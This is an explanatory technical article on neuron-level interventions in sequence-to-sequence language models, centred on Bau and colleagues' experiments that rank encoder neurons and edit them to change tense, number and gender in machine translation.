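# Neuron-Level Interventions for Understanding and Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Language Models

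## Neurons in sequence-to-sequence models and what changing them can show

A neural network that translates a sentence turns it into lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a score for every word it could output next. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position. In a neuron-level intervention, a researcher overwrites one or a few activations while the network runs, lets the rest of the computation continue as usual, and compares the output with that of a run without the change. Researchers use the method to learn how a neuron contributes to the output and to find and correct the model's mistakes.

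A sequence-to-sequence model turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one or an article into its summary. Machine translation is the classic case, and much of the early work on single neurons in language models used translation systems.

### How an encoder-decoder produces a sentence

Most translation models of this kind have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. Both work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up each input token in a table that holds one vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. The encoder then computes a new vector for each input position, called an encoder state, which reflects the token at that position and the tokens around it.

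The decoder generates one token at a time. It draws on the encoder states through attention, a mechanism that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced for translation. Before it outputs token $i$, their decoder gives each encoder state $h_j$ a score that depends on the decoder's own current state. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The decoder then takes the weighted sum

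$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

and combines it with its own state and the previous output word to compute a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The system picks a word, usually after comparing several partial translations, and feeds that word back in for the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a token that marks the end of the sentence.

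Earlier encoder-decoders had no attention and compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. On English-to-French translation, Bahdanau and colleagues measured 26.75 BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations) with attention and 17.82 without it, and the advantage was clearer on long sentences. Attention also affects interventions, because the same fact can reach the decoder from several positions instead of only through that vector. When their model translated "the man" as "l'homme", it placed weight on both English words to produce the article, because the right French article depends on the noun that follows. If a researcher overwrites a neuron in the final encoder state of "the", the state of "man" stays the same, and the decoder may still get the information from there.

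The encoder and decoder of 2014 were recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence. Its encoder is a stack of six layers, each with a self-attention part that moves information between positions and a feed-forward part that processes every position separately. The six decoder layers have the same two parts and a third that attends to the encoder's output. A mask in the decoder blocks information from later positions, since those tokens do not exist yet when the model generates text.

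A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3 or Llama, has no separate encoder and processes the prompt and output as one sequence in a single stack of layers. Its causal mask means that the activations at a noun depend only on the text up to that point, whereas in an encoder they can also depend on later words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on decoder-only models but describes most of its insights as relevant to encoder-decoders too. That is a reasonable starting assumption for methods, but results about particular neurons still need to be tested in each kind of model.

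### Where the neurons sit

A recurrent network keeps a hidden vector and updates it at every step. In its simplest form, with $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ and $W$ and $U$ for tables of learned weights, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}),$$

where tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give its update as

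$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The vector $g$ holds candidate new content. The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, respectively set how much of the old cell stays, how much new content enters, and how much of the cell passes into the hidden vector.

A neuron in such a network is one coordinate of $h_t$ or $c_t$. Because the cell carries over from step to step, an intervention at one word can persist many steps later. If a neuron's forget gate $f$ stays at 0.99, about 90% of a change to its cell remains after ten steps, compared with about 0.1% if the gate stays at 0.5 (ignoring effects that return through the other gates). Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time.

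Transformers have a different layout. Each token position has a vector that starts as the token's embedding, the entry from the lookup table, and every layer adds its results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If $r^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, then

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

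The 2017 transformer rescales the vector after each addition, a step called layer normalization. Later models instead rescale only the copy that each part takes as input, so the stream remains a plain sum.

The neurons are inside the feed-forward parts. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, a feed-forward part takes a vector of 512 numbers, widens it to 2,048, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the 2,048 separately, and projects the result back to 512. Each number in the wide middle layer is the activation of one neuron. With six encoder layers, that makes 12,288 neurons, each with its own activation at every input position, and the decoder has as many again. For an input vector $x$, the activation of neuron $i$ and the output of the whole part are

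$$a_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b.$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's set of input weights, $v_i$ is its output vector, and $b_i$ and $b$ are learned constants. In the original transformer, $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likens the layer to a memory in which $k_i$ is a key that matches certain inputs and $v_i$ is the value that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to the match. If a researcher sets every neuron in the layer to zero, the layer still outputs $b$, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps in its version of the formula. Llama and some other recent models have no such constants.

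The sum gives the immediate effect of an intervention. If a researcher replaces $a_i$ with $a_i'$, the layer's output at that position changes by exactly $(a_i' - a_i)\,v_i$. Later effects are harder to predict because all later layers take the altered stream as input and respond to it non-linearly.

There is a mathematical reason to prefer calling the units of the wide middle layer neurons, although the term could also apply to the coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream, so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, the model's outputs stay the same, setting aside the details of layer normalization. No coordinate of the stream is therefore special. Rotating the middle layer would change the result, because $\phi$ acts on each number separately. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, acting on each number separately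 makes single neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own, though it does not guarantee it.

This choice can greatly change how many units are needed to account for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the decoder-only model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice of verb form when all other units are set to their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller with middle-layer neurons than with coordinates of the feed-forward output, and roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. The study counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates, which made neurons look less useful than they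 are.

### Ways to overwrite an activation

A model can continue the unfinished sentence "The parents" with "are" or "is". A convenient way to compare the two is the margin, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A margin of 2 means "are" is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as probable as "is", a margin of 0 means they are equally probable, and a negative margin means "is" is more probable. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so its behaviour after the run is unchanged.

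An intervention overwrites an activation during a run and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. Ablation is meant to remove a neuron's contribution by replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Resampling replaces the activation with the neuron's value on another, arbitrarily chosen input. Patching uses the value from an input that the researcher has chosen for contrast, such as "The parent" in place of "The parents". Clamping holds the neuron at a chosen value to push the output a certain way.

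Authors use different terms for zero ablation, which means setting a neuron or dimension to zero. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, call it erasing a dimension, while Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, call it clamping neurons to zero.

### Information present, information used, and control

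A researcher may want to know three separate things about a neuron: whether it contains information about some property, whether the model uses that information to produce its output, and whether changing the neuron changes the output as intended. The answers can differ widely, as a small invented model shows.

Suppose neurons A and B are both +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and the margin is twice A's activation. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, can predict grammatical number from either neuron with 100% accuracy. No classifier can distinguish the two neurons, because their values are always identical. For a plural subject, zeroing A reduces the margin from 2 to 0, while zeroing B leaves it at 2, so the model uses only A even though both neurons contain the information.

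Zeroing A only produces a tie between the singular and plural verbs. To make the model choose "is", the researcher has to set A to −1, its value for singular nouns, which moves the margin to −2.

If we add a neuron C that stays at 0 on all ordinary inputs and make the margin 2A + 5C, ordinary sentences give the same margins as before. C carries no information about number, but writing −1 into it for a plural noun changes the margin to −3, a stronger effect than writing −1 into A.

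| Neuron | Predicts number? | Margin after writing 0 (plural noun) | Margin after writing −1 (plural noun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | −2 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| C | No | 2 | −3 |

So neither a successful edit nor an accurate probe proves by itself that the model relies on the neuron in normal operation. Dalvi and colleagues tested the first two questions separately in recurrent translation and language models. They trained a classifier to predict properties such as part of speech from encoder activations, and ranked neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. They then ablated neurons in two places, zeroing them in the classifier's input to test where the information lies, and in the translation model itself to test whether translation depends on them, as measured by the loss in BLEU.

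Answering even the first question requires a baseline. For English parts of speech, their classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on the translation encoder's activations, while giving each word its most frequent tag reached 91.6%. The classifier could therefore have achieved most of its accuracy from word identity alone, even if the encoder had extracted no grammatical information from context.

### Early work on single neurons

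The first studies mostly observed neurons without changing them. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the activation of single cells. One cell's activation was high at the start of each line and decayed until the line ended, so it served as a counter of line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code's indentation increased. The quotation cell tracked passages of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over at most 100. These patterns are good evidence that the information was present, but without an intervention the study could not establish whether the predictions depended on those cells.

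Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) extended the search to translation, examining neurons that track sentence length. These neurons are relevant to how a decoder stops after a suitable number of words.

Li and colleagues made interventions systematic in the same year. They scored a dimension's importance by setting it to zero and measuring the proportional change in the model's log-probability for the correct label, averaged over examples. If the negative log-probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for instance, the proportional change is 2. They applied the score to small feed-forward networks that label words, with 50-number word vectors as input. With the widely used GloVe vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant instead, and when they removed both and retrained again, accuracy did not fall. Both dimensions correlate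 with word frequency. A trained network can thus depend heavily on a dimension that the task does not require, so damage from an ablation is evidence only about that network as trained, and another network could do the same task in another way.

The best-known early case is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent model with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. It learned to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character), without sentiment labels. A threshold on a single unit was enough to sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit's value while the model wrote reviews, the reviews were favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1.

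Some of the negative samples also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data held over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The evidence is limited to sample texts, with no count of how often the clamp worked. Even so, the same unit both predicted sentiment and steered it, and a probe or a coloured plot could not have shown that it did both. The model was a language model with no encoder. Dalvi and colleagues applied neuron ablation to encoder-decoder translation the next year, and Bau and colleagues overwrote neurons in translation models to change grammatical features of the output.

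### What transparency and debugging require

Dalvi and colleagues describe their aim as transparency, by which they mean identifying which dimensions of a trained model are responsible for which properties. For this purpose, researchers intervene on a neuron to measure what it contributes. The intervention may ruin the translation, but the damage is informative as long as the researcher can trace it to the loss of the neuron's contribution and not to a value that the later layers never received in training. The result also has to hold over many inputs, because a description of what a neuron does is a general claim.

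Li and colleagues supplied the basic idea for debugging a wrong output, which is to check whether erasing something harms or improves the prediction. The model was relying on whatever was erased if the right answer becomes less likely, and was misled by it if the right answer becomes more likely. They demonstrated the second case by erasing words in a recurrent model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. Erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction, which traced the error to the model's handling of a normally negative word. The same reasoning applies to neurons.

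Unlike an explanation, a correction must produce the right output, whereas an ablation may only produce a tie. It should also leave correct outputs alone. Dalvi and colleagues suggest uses such as controlling whether a German translation addresses the reader with the formal "Sie" or the familiar "du". An edit that did this but garbled the rest of the sentence would be of little use to a translator, even if it revealed a lot about the neuron.

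An edit can also correct the output without showing what caused the mistake. Suppose neuron A in the invented model above wrongly takes the value −1 for a plural noun, so the margin is −2 and the model outputs "is". Setting A to +1 restores the margin of 2. Setting C to +1 also corrects the output, with a margin of 3, although C had no part in the mistake. Even the edit to A doesn't show why A had the wrong value, since the cause may lie in an earlier layer or in how the encoder handled the noun.

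## A full example from machine translation

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues took one set of translation models through every stage of a neuron-level study. They ranked the neurons, zeroed the top-ranked ones to see how much worse the translations became, and worked out what some of them respond to. They then overwrote a few neurons to change the tense, number or gender of a translated word.

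### The models and their score

The training data came from the United Nations parallel corpus, a collection of UN documents in several languages. The researchers trained models to translate from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, as well as auto-encoders, which reproduce their English input. They trained three models for each of the six output languages, 18 in total, each on a different set of 500,000 sentences. Each model is an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention, two layers and 500 neurons per layer. A small network builds the word vectors from characters, so the encoder can use endings such as "-ed".

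The study covers only the top layer of the encoder, which has 500 neurons in each model. Because all 18 models take English input, the researchers could run them on the same sentences and compare activations word by word.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the fraction of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, where a repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs there. The score is

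$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The factor $B$ penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then $B$ is $e^{1-r/c}$ when $c < r$ and 1 otherwise. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the fractions.

Changing one verb can sharply lower a sentence's BLEU score. Suppose the reference is "El Comité apoyó los esfuerzos de las autoridades" ("The Committee supported the efforts of the authorities"), and the output differs only in using the present tense "apoya". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven two-word sequences, three of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.125, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of about 59, which is 41 points below a perfect score. The score falls by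 the same amount when a researcher changes the verb on purpose.

### Ranking neurons by comparing models

Bau and colleagues hypothesized that separately trained translation models learn similar properties, so the important neurons in one model should have counterparts in the others. This let them rank neurons without the grammatical labels that Dalvi and colleagues' probe-based rankings require.

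Let $x_i^m$ stand for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the words of a text, and let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation, which is 1 or −1 when two neurons rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The simplest ranking, MaxCorr, looks for the best match in any other model:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|.$$

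MinCorr finds the best match in each of the other models separately and keeps the worst of these best matches:

$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \; \max_j \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|.$$

Suppose neuron P's best match has a correlation of 0.9 in one model and 0.3 in another, while neuron Q's best matches have correlations of 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr ranks P higher because it compares each neuron's highest correlation, 0.9 for P and 0.7 for Q. MinCorr compares the lowest, 0.3 and 0.6, so it ranks Q higher and favors neurons with a reasonable match in every model. Both formulas use the absolute value of the correlation, since a network can represent the past tense with a negative value as easily as a positive one if its later weights account for the sign.

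A property that takes up one neuron in one model may be spread over several in another, and then no single pair of neurons correlates strongly. The regression ranking allows for this by predicting the neuron from all the neurons of another model together. It fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ and uses the remaining error,

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(x_i^m(t) - w \cdot x^{m'}(t) - b\right)^2,$$

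where $T$ is the number of words and $x^{m'}(t)$ is the full vector of the other model at word $t$. A small error gives a high rank.

The last method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. It first reduces each model's activations to enough dimensions to keep 99% of their variance. It then looks for a direction $u$ in one model and a direction $v$ in the other whose values correlate as strongly as possible,

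$$\max_{u,\,v}\; \rho(u \cdot x^m,\; v \cdot x^{m'}),$$

and repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlation of each pair determines its rank.

Training many models takes a lot of compute, so Bau and colleagues also tried comparing a finished model with copies saved earlier in the same training run. Of the top 50 neurons under MaxCorr, 34 matched those from the comparison between models for English-Spanish and 33 did for English-Arabic, so one training run can recover about two thirds of the list.

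The method also depends on how many neurons have counterparts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across five decoder-only GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. On 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, which supports choosing shared neurons as candidates. But this choice leaves out most of a model's neurons, some of which may still matter for a particular mistake.

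### Zeroing the top and bottom of the list

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero at every source word, and then let the decoder translate. Because the encoder had already finished, zeroing neurons at one word could not affect how it encoded the others.

In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons (10% of the layer) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. The result was similar for MaxCorr, MinCorr and the regression ranking, and the top neurons also mattered more than the bottom ones in the other language pairs. BLEU fell faster with SVCCA, where removing the top five directions lowered it by 15 points and removing 50 left the translations poor.

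The gap between the top and the bottom of the list is good evidence that shared neurons carry more of what the decoder needs. However, the evidence is about groups of 50, and a few neurons in each group could account for most of the loss. An SVCCA direction can combine all 500 neurons, so removing five directions can alter the whole vector, whereas zeroing five neurons leaves the other 495 unchanged. The SVCCA result therefore doesn't mean that one direction matters as much as ten neurons.

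### What the top neurons respond to

Many of the top neurons track a word's position in the sentence. To measure this, Bau and colleagues computed how much of a neuron's variance disappears once the position is known:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average variance of } x \text{ among words at the same position}}{\text{overall variance of } x}.$$

For neuron 464 of an English-Spanish model, position accounts for 92% of the variance and the identity of the word for 10%. For neuron 260, which responds to "and", "or" and similar words, position accounts for 0.71% and the word for 94%. The two percentages can add up to more than 100, as they do for neuron 124 (77% and 48%), because some words tend to occur at particular positions.

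In the catalogue of top neurons, 13 of MinCorr's first 20 are labelled as position neurons, compared with four of MaxCorr's. Position is a simple property that every translation model seems to need, which would explain why it is common in MinCorr's ranking, where a neuron ranks highly only if it has a counterpart in every model. Erasing MinCorr's top neurons may therefore have removed the decoder's information about word positions, and without it the decoder would do badly on almost any sentence, whatever its grammar.

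Other neurons distinguish words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets from words outside them. For each neuron, the researchers fitted one bell curve to its activations on words inside and another to its activations on words outside, then classified each word by which curve fitted better. They scored the classifier with F1, which is high only if it finds most of the words inside parentheses and wrongly flags few others. In one English-Russian model, the best neuron scored 0.81 and the second best 0.15, so a single neuron held most of the readily available information. In one of the English-Arabic models, the top two neurons scored 0.45 and 0.41, so neither stood out. Models with the same design can therefore differ in how much they concentrate a property in one neuron.

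In an English-Arabic model, the tense neuron, neuron 8, tends to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". It is also negative on the irregular "held", so it doesn't just detect the ending "-ed". However, its F1 is only about 0.66, and it is weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like "recognizes".

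Bau and colleagues then found the neuron's closest match in each of the other models. In seven of the 14 other translation models, that match was also the model's best predictor of tense. The matches in the three auto-encoders correlated weakly with the original (−0.03, −0.19 and −0.33), and the researchers concluded that tense neurons emerge in models that translate and not in models that only copy. But in their own table, the match in the third auto-encoder scores 0.51 and is that model's best tense predictor, which weakens the conclusion, and three auto-encoders are too few to settle the matter.

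Comparing models can also find neurons that nobody would have thought to look for. One neuron responds strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence and not at all to numbers elsewhere, which fits the numbered clauses in UN resolutions. A probe could find this neuron only if someone had first labeled such numbers.

### Changing tense, number and gender

The practical motive for the last experiment was gender bias. Turkish has a pronoun, "o", that can mean "he" or "she", and in September 2018 Google Translate rendered one sentence with it as "he is a doctor" and another as "she is a nurse". If the correct gender is known from another source, an edit to the right neuron might produce the correct pronoun. The protocol has five steps:

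1. Tag the words of the source and target sentences in a development set for the property, such as past or present tense, with an automatic tagger.
2. Link each source word to the target words that translate it, with an alignment program trained on two million UN sentences.
3. For every encoder neuron, test how well its activation at a source word predicts the property of the linked target word, and rank the neurons by the result.
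4. At each source word with the property to be changed, write a chosen value α into the top $k$ neurons, and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag and align the new translation, and count a success if the source word now links to a target word with the desired property.

The predictor in step 3 predicts a property of the translation, whereas the one used for the parentheses neurons predicts a property of the English. This matters most for gender, because English words such as "measures" have no grammatical gender but their Spanish translations do.

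The paper gives the value to write as

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's mean activation for the property to change from, $\mu_2$ is its mean for the property to change to, and β is a number that the researcher chooses. With these definitions, a positive β moves the activation the wrong way. Suppose a neuron averages −0.3 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, and the aim is to turn past into present. Then β = 1 gives −0.8, which is further into the past, whereas β = −1 gives 0.2, the present-tense mean, and β = −2 gives 0.7. The 2018 version by Bau and colleagues has the same formula and the same definitions. Either β must be negative or the paper has swapped the labels of the two means. An unambiguous way to write the same family of values is

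$$\alpha = \mu_{\text{to}} + \gamma(\mu_{\text{to}} - \mu_{\text{from}}),$$

where γ = 0 writes the target mean and a larger γ overshoots it.

Tense proved the easiest property to control. The researchers changed a single neuron in an English-Spanish model, at the value that worked best, and counted the tense of the resulting translations:

| Change attempted | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total | Success rate |
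|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

The old tense alone remained in only 7% of the past-tense cases and 8% of the present-tense cases. Most failures fall under "neither" (25% and 42% of cases), where the source word no longer links to any word with a tense. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success, but it is still a failure for someone who wants to correct a verb. The table has no row for unedited translations, and some English verbs may well have had a tenseless translation before the edit, so the counts can't be used to tell how many tenses the edit erased.

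The translations lost about 2 BLEU points at the best success rate for tense. This loss is hard to interpret as a measure of side effects. Part of it must come from the intended change, since the reference translation keeps the original tense, as in the example with "apoya". An average over many sentences can also hide a few ruined translations. Counting how often the words around the verb changed would have separated side effects from the intended change, but the study uses only BLEU.

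Number and gender were harder to control. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, both with the top five neurons, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that models spread these properties over more neurons than they do tense. Gender may also be harder to change because a Spanish verb has both past and present forms but most nouns have only one gender, so the decoder often has to find a different noun to meet the success criterion. In their example, the unedited translation of "Questions relating to information" begins with the feminine "Cuestiones relativas", and the edit produces the masculine "Temas relativos", which replaces "questions" with "topics". Controlling the gender of such nouns is also a different task from choosing between "he" and "she" for a doctor, so the 21% may be a poor guide to how well the method would reduce the bias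 that motivated it.

### One phrase at nine values

The researchers changed one number neuron at the word "parties" in the phrase "The interested parties", and the result depended on the value they set. This neuron is normally negative for plural nouns and positive for singular ones.

| Value written | Spanish translation | Approximate meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | open particular | plural |
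| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | interested observations | plural |
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | the interested parties | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | the interested party | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | interested matter | singular |
| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | great useful | singular |

At 0.125, the edit makes the noun singular, and the article and adjective change to agree with it, even though the edit changed only the encoder state for "parties". Bau and colleagues attribute this agreement to the decoder, which has learned to produce consistent Spanish phrases.

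Only one of the four positive values gives the singular of the original noun. At 0.25 the translation already uses a different noun, and at 0.5 the phrase is singular but meaningless. "Gran útil" would count as a success if the alignment linked either word to "parties" and the tagger marked that word as singular. A high success rate could therefore include many useless translations.

Setting this neuron to zero leaves the phrase plural, so the decoder probably gets the plural from other neurons or other words as well. In a Spanish example, setting a tense neuron to zero was enough to change the tense. The model normally translates "supported" in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" with the past "apoyó", but it produced the present "apoya" when the neuron was set to zero, so the past tense in that sentence did depend on the neuron. Setting the neuron to −3 gave the imperfect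 "apoyaba" ("was supporting").

The researchers also changed this sentence from past to present in the other four languages, but set the neuron to extreme values in some of them: 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. A coordinate of an LSTM's hidden vector always lies between −1 and 1, so no ordinary sentence could produce such values. The decoder's output was still sensible. In Chinese, which does not usually mark tense on the verb, the output gained 正在, which marks an action in progress. These edits show that the neuron can control the verb, but they are weak evidence that it does so in normal operation. The same was true of neuron C in the previous section's invented model.

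Bau and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the example sentences to illustrate the method, so the success rates are better evidence. But those rates may be somewhat too high. The protocol mentions only a development set, and the reported rates are for the best values tried, so the neuron and value may have been chosen using the same sentences that were used to measure success. The study also doesn't describe a control that makes equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons, so it is uncertain how much of the effect is specific to the selected neurons. It would be surprising, though, if arbitrary changes turned such a large share of past-tense verbs into the present tense.

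### Later work on translation

Bau and colleagues expected their approach to work on transformers but left the test to future work. None of the closest later studies repeats the tense, number and gender experiment on a transformer translation model, though they cover parts of it, often in other kinds of model.

*Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Saxena, 2024), a thesis originally submitted in 2020, reports a related experiment to the erasure one, using recurrent translation models. Saxena trained encoder-decoders on German, French and Spanish in turn, with about 40,000 sentence pairs. Pruning neurons selected by their activity lowered BLEU, made the model forget more of the languages it had learned earlier, and did not improve robustness.

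Translation researchers working with transformers have mostly used neurons to organize training. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) shares some neurons across all language pairs and assigns the rest to particular pairs according to their importance to those pairs. *Neuron Specialization* (2024) identifies feed-forward neurons that specialize in certain translation tasks, then continues training with the layers divided according to that specialization. Both support the idea that some neurons matter more for one language pair than for another, but neither overwrites an activation to change the grammar of a trained model's output.

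Decoder-only models can also translate, and experiments on them test what determines the language they write in or whether they translate at all. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that setting language-specific neurons to chosen activations can drastically change the probability that the model writes in the target language. In *Translation Heads* (2026), Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues studied attention heads, which are the separate units inside an attention layer, rather than neurons. They tested three model families in 20 translation directions and found that one small set of heads governs the output language and another preserves the sentence's meaning. Changing 1% of the relevant heads made the models translate about as well without an instruction as with one.

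*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) is relevant to the hypothesis behind the rankings. It identifies internal features that start a translation when amplified. The findings carried over from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one, but not from Gemma to LLaMA. Bau and colleagues used the same architecture for all 18 models, so their results don't rule out that findings about neurons also fail to carry over between architectures.

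Later work on grammar control has mostly used language models that were not built for translation. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) changed neurons and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. They found two sets of neurons, one for sentences where the verb directly follows its subject and another for sentences where other words separate them. If translation encoders work similarly, a fixed group of five number neurons would work better for some sentences than others, which might help explain the 37%.

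Two other studies use stricter measures of success. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) counts how often an encoder-only model predicts the same word with a different grammatical value, so a replacement like "Gran útil" would not qualify. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender produced this change in 37% of cases. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), two people judged 200 outputs from a gender-rewriting task. Compared with the unmodified model, the neuron edits raised the share of outputs with the intended gender by more than seven percentage points and lowered the share that preserved the overall meaning by 2.75 points. However, one of the two annotators judged that every edited output had kept its meaning.

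## Finding candidate neurons

Cross-model correlation ranks neurons by how much they matter to translation in general, and it requires several trained models. A researcher studying one behaviour, such as the choice of tense, needs a ranking for that behaviour. Testing every neuron is practical in the 500-neuron encoder layer that Bau and colleagues studied, but modern models are far larger. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a decoder-only model, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

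Finding the best group of neurons is even harder. Each layer of BERT-base, an encoder-only model that predicts missing words, outputs 768 numbers per token, and there are about $10^{79}$ ways to choose 50 of them. Practical methods therefore only approximate the best ranking.

In the studies of BERT and similar models below, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output in the residual stream. The studies of LLaMA models instead use neurons in the wide hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks.

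### Weights of a linear probe

The linear classifier that Dalvi and colleagues use to rank neurons has one weight for every combination of neuron and label. They train it on about 20,000 sentences, using the activation vector $z_i$ and the label $l_i$ of each word. For an activation vector $z$, the classifier's probability for label $l$ is

$$P(l \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z)}.$$

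Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i \log P(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \sum |\theta| + \lambda_2 \sum \theta^2.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes many weights to exactly zero, while the $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight over correlated neurons. Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons for one label by absolute weight. To rank them across all labels, they take the top neurons for each label that together account for a small percentage of that label's total weight. They then raise the percentage step by step and add the new neurons to the list.

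Zeroing all but the top 10% of neurons reduced the classifier's accuracy on English parts of speech from 93.5% to 69.8%, and keeping only the bottom 10% reduced it to 15.8%. The gap shrank when the classifier was retrained on each group, to 89.1% for the top neurons and 80.6% for the bottom ones. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a neuron carries no information about the property.

The method requires labelled words and one trained classifier, plus a search for suitable values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated this search by maximizing

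$$0.5\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - 0.5\,(A_0 - A_\lambda).$$

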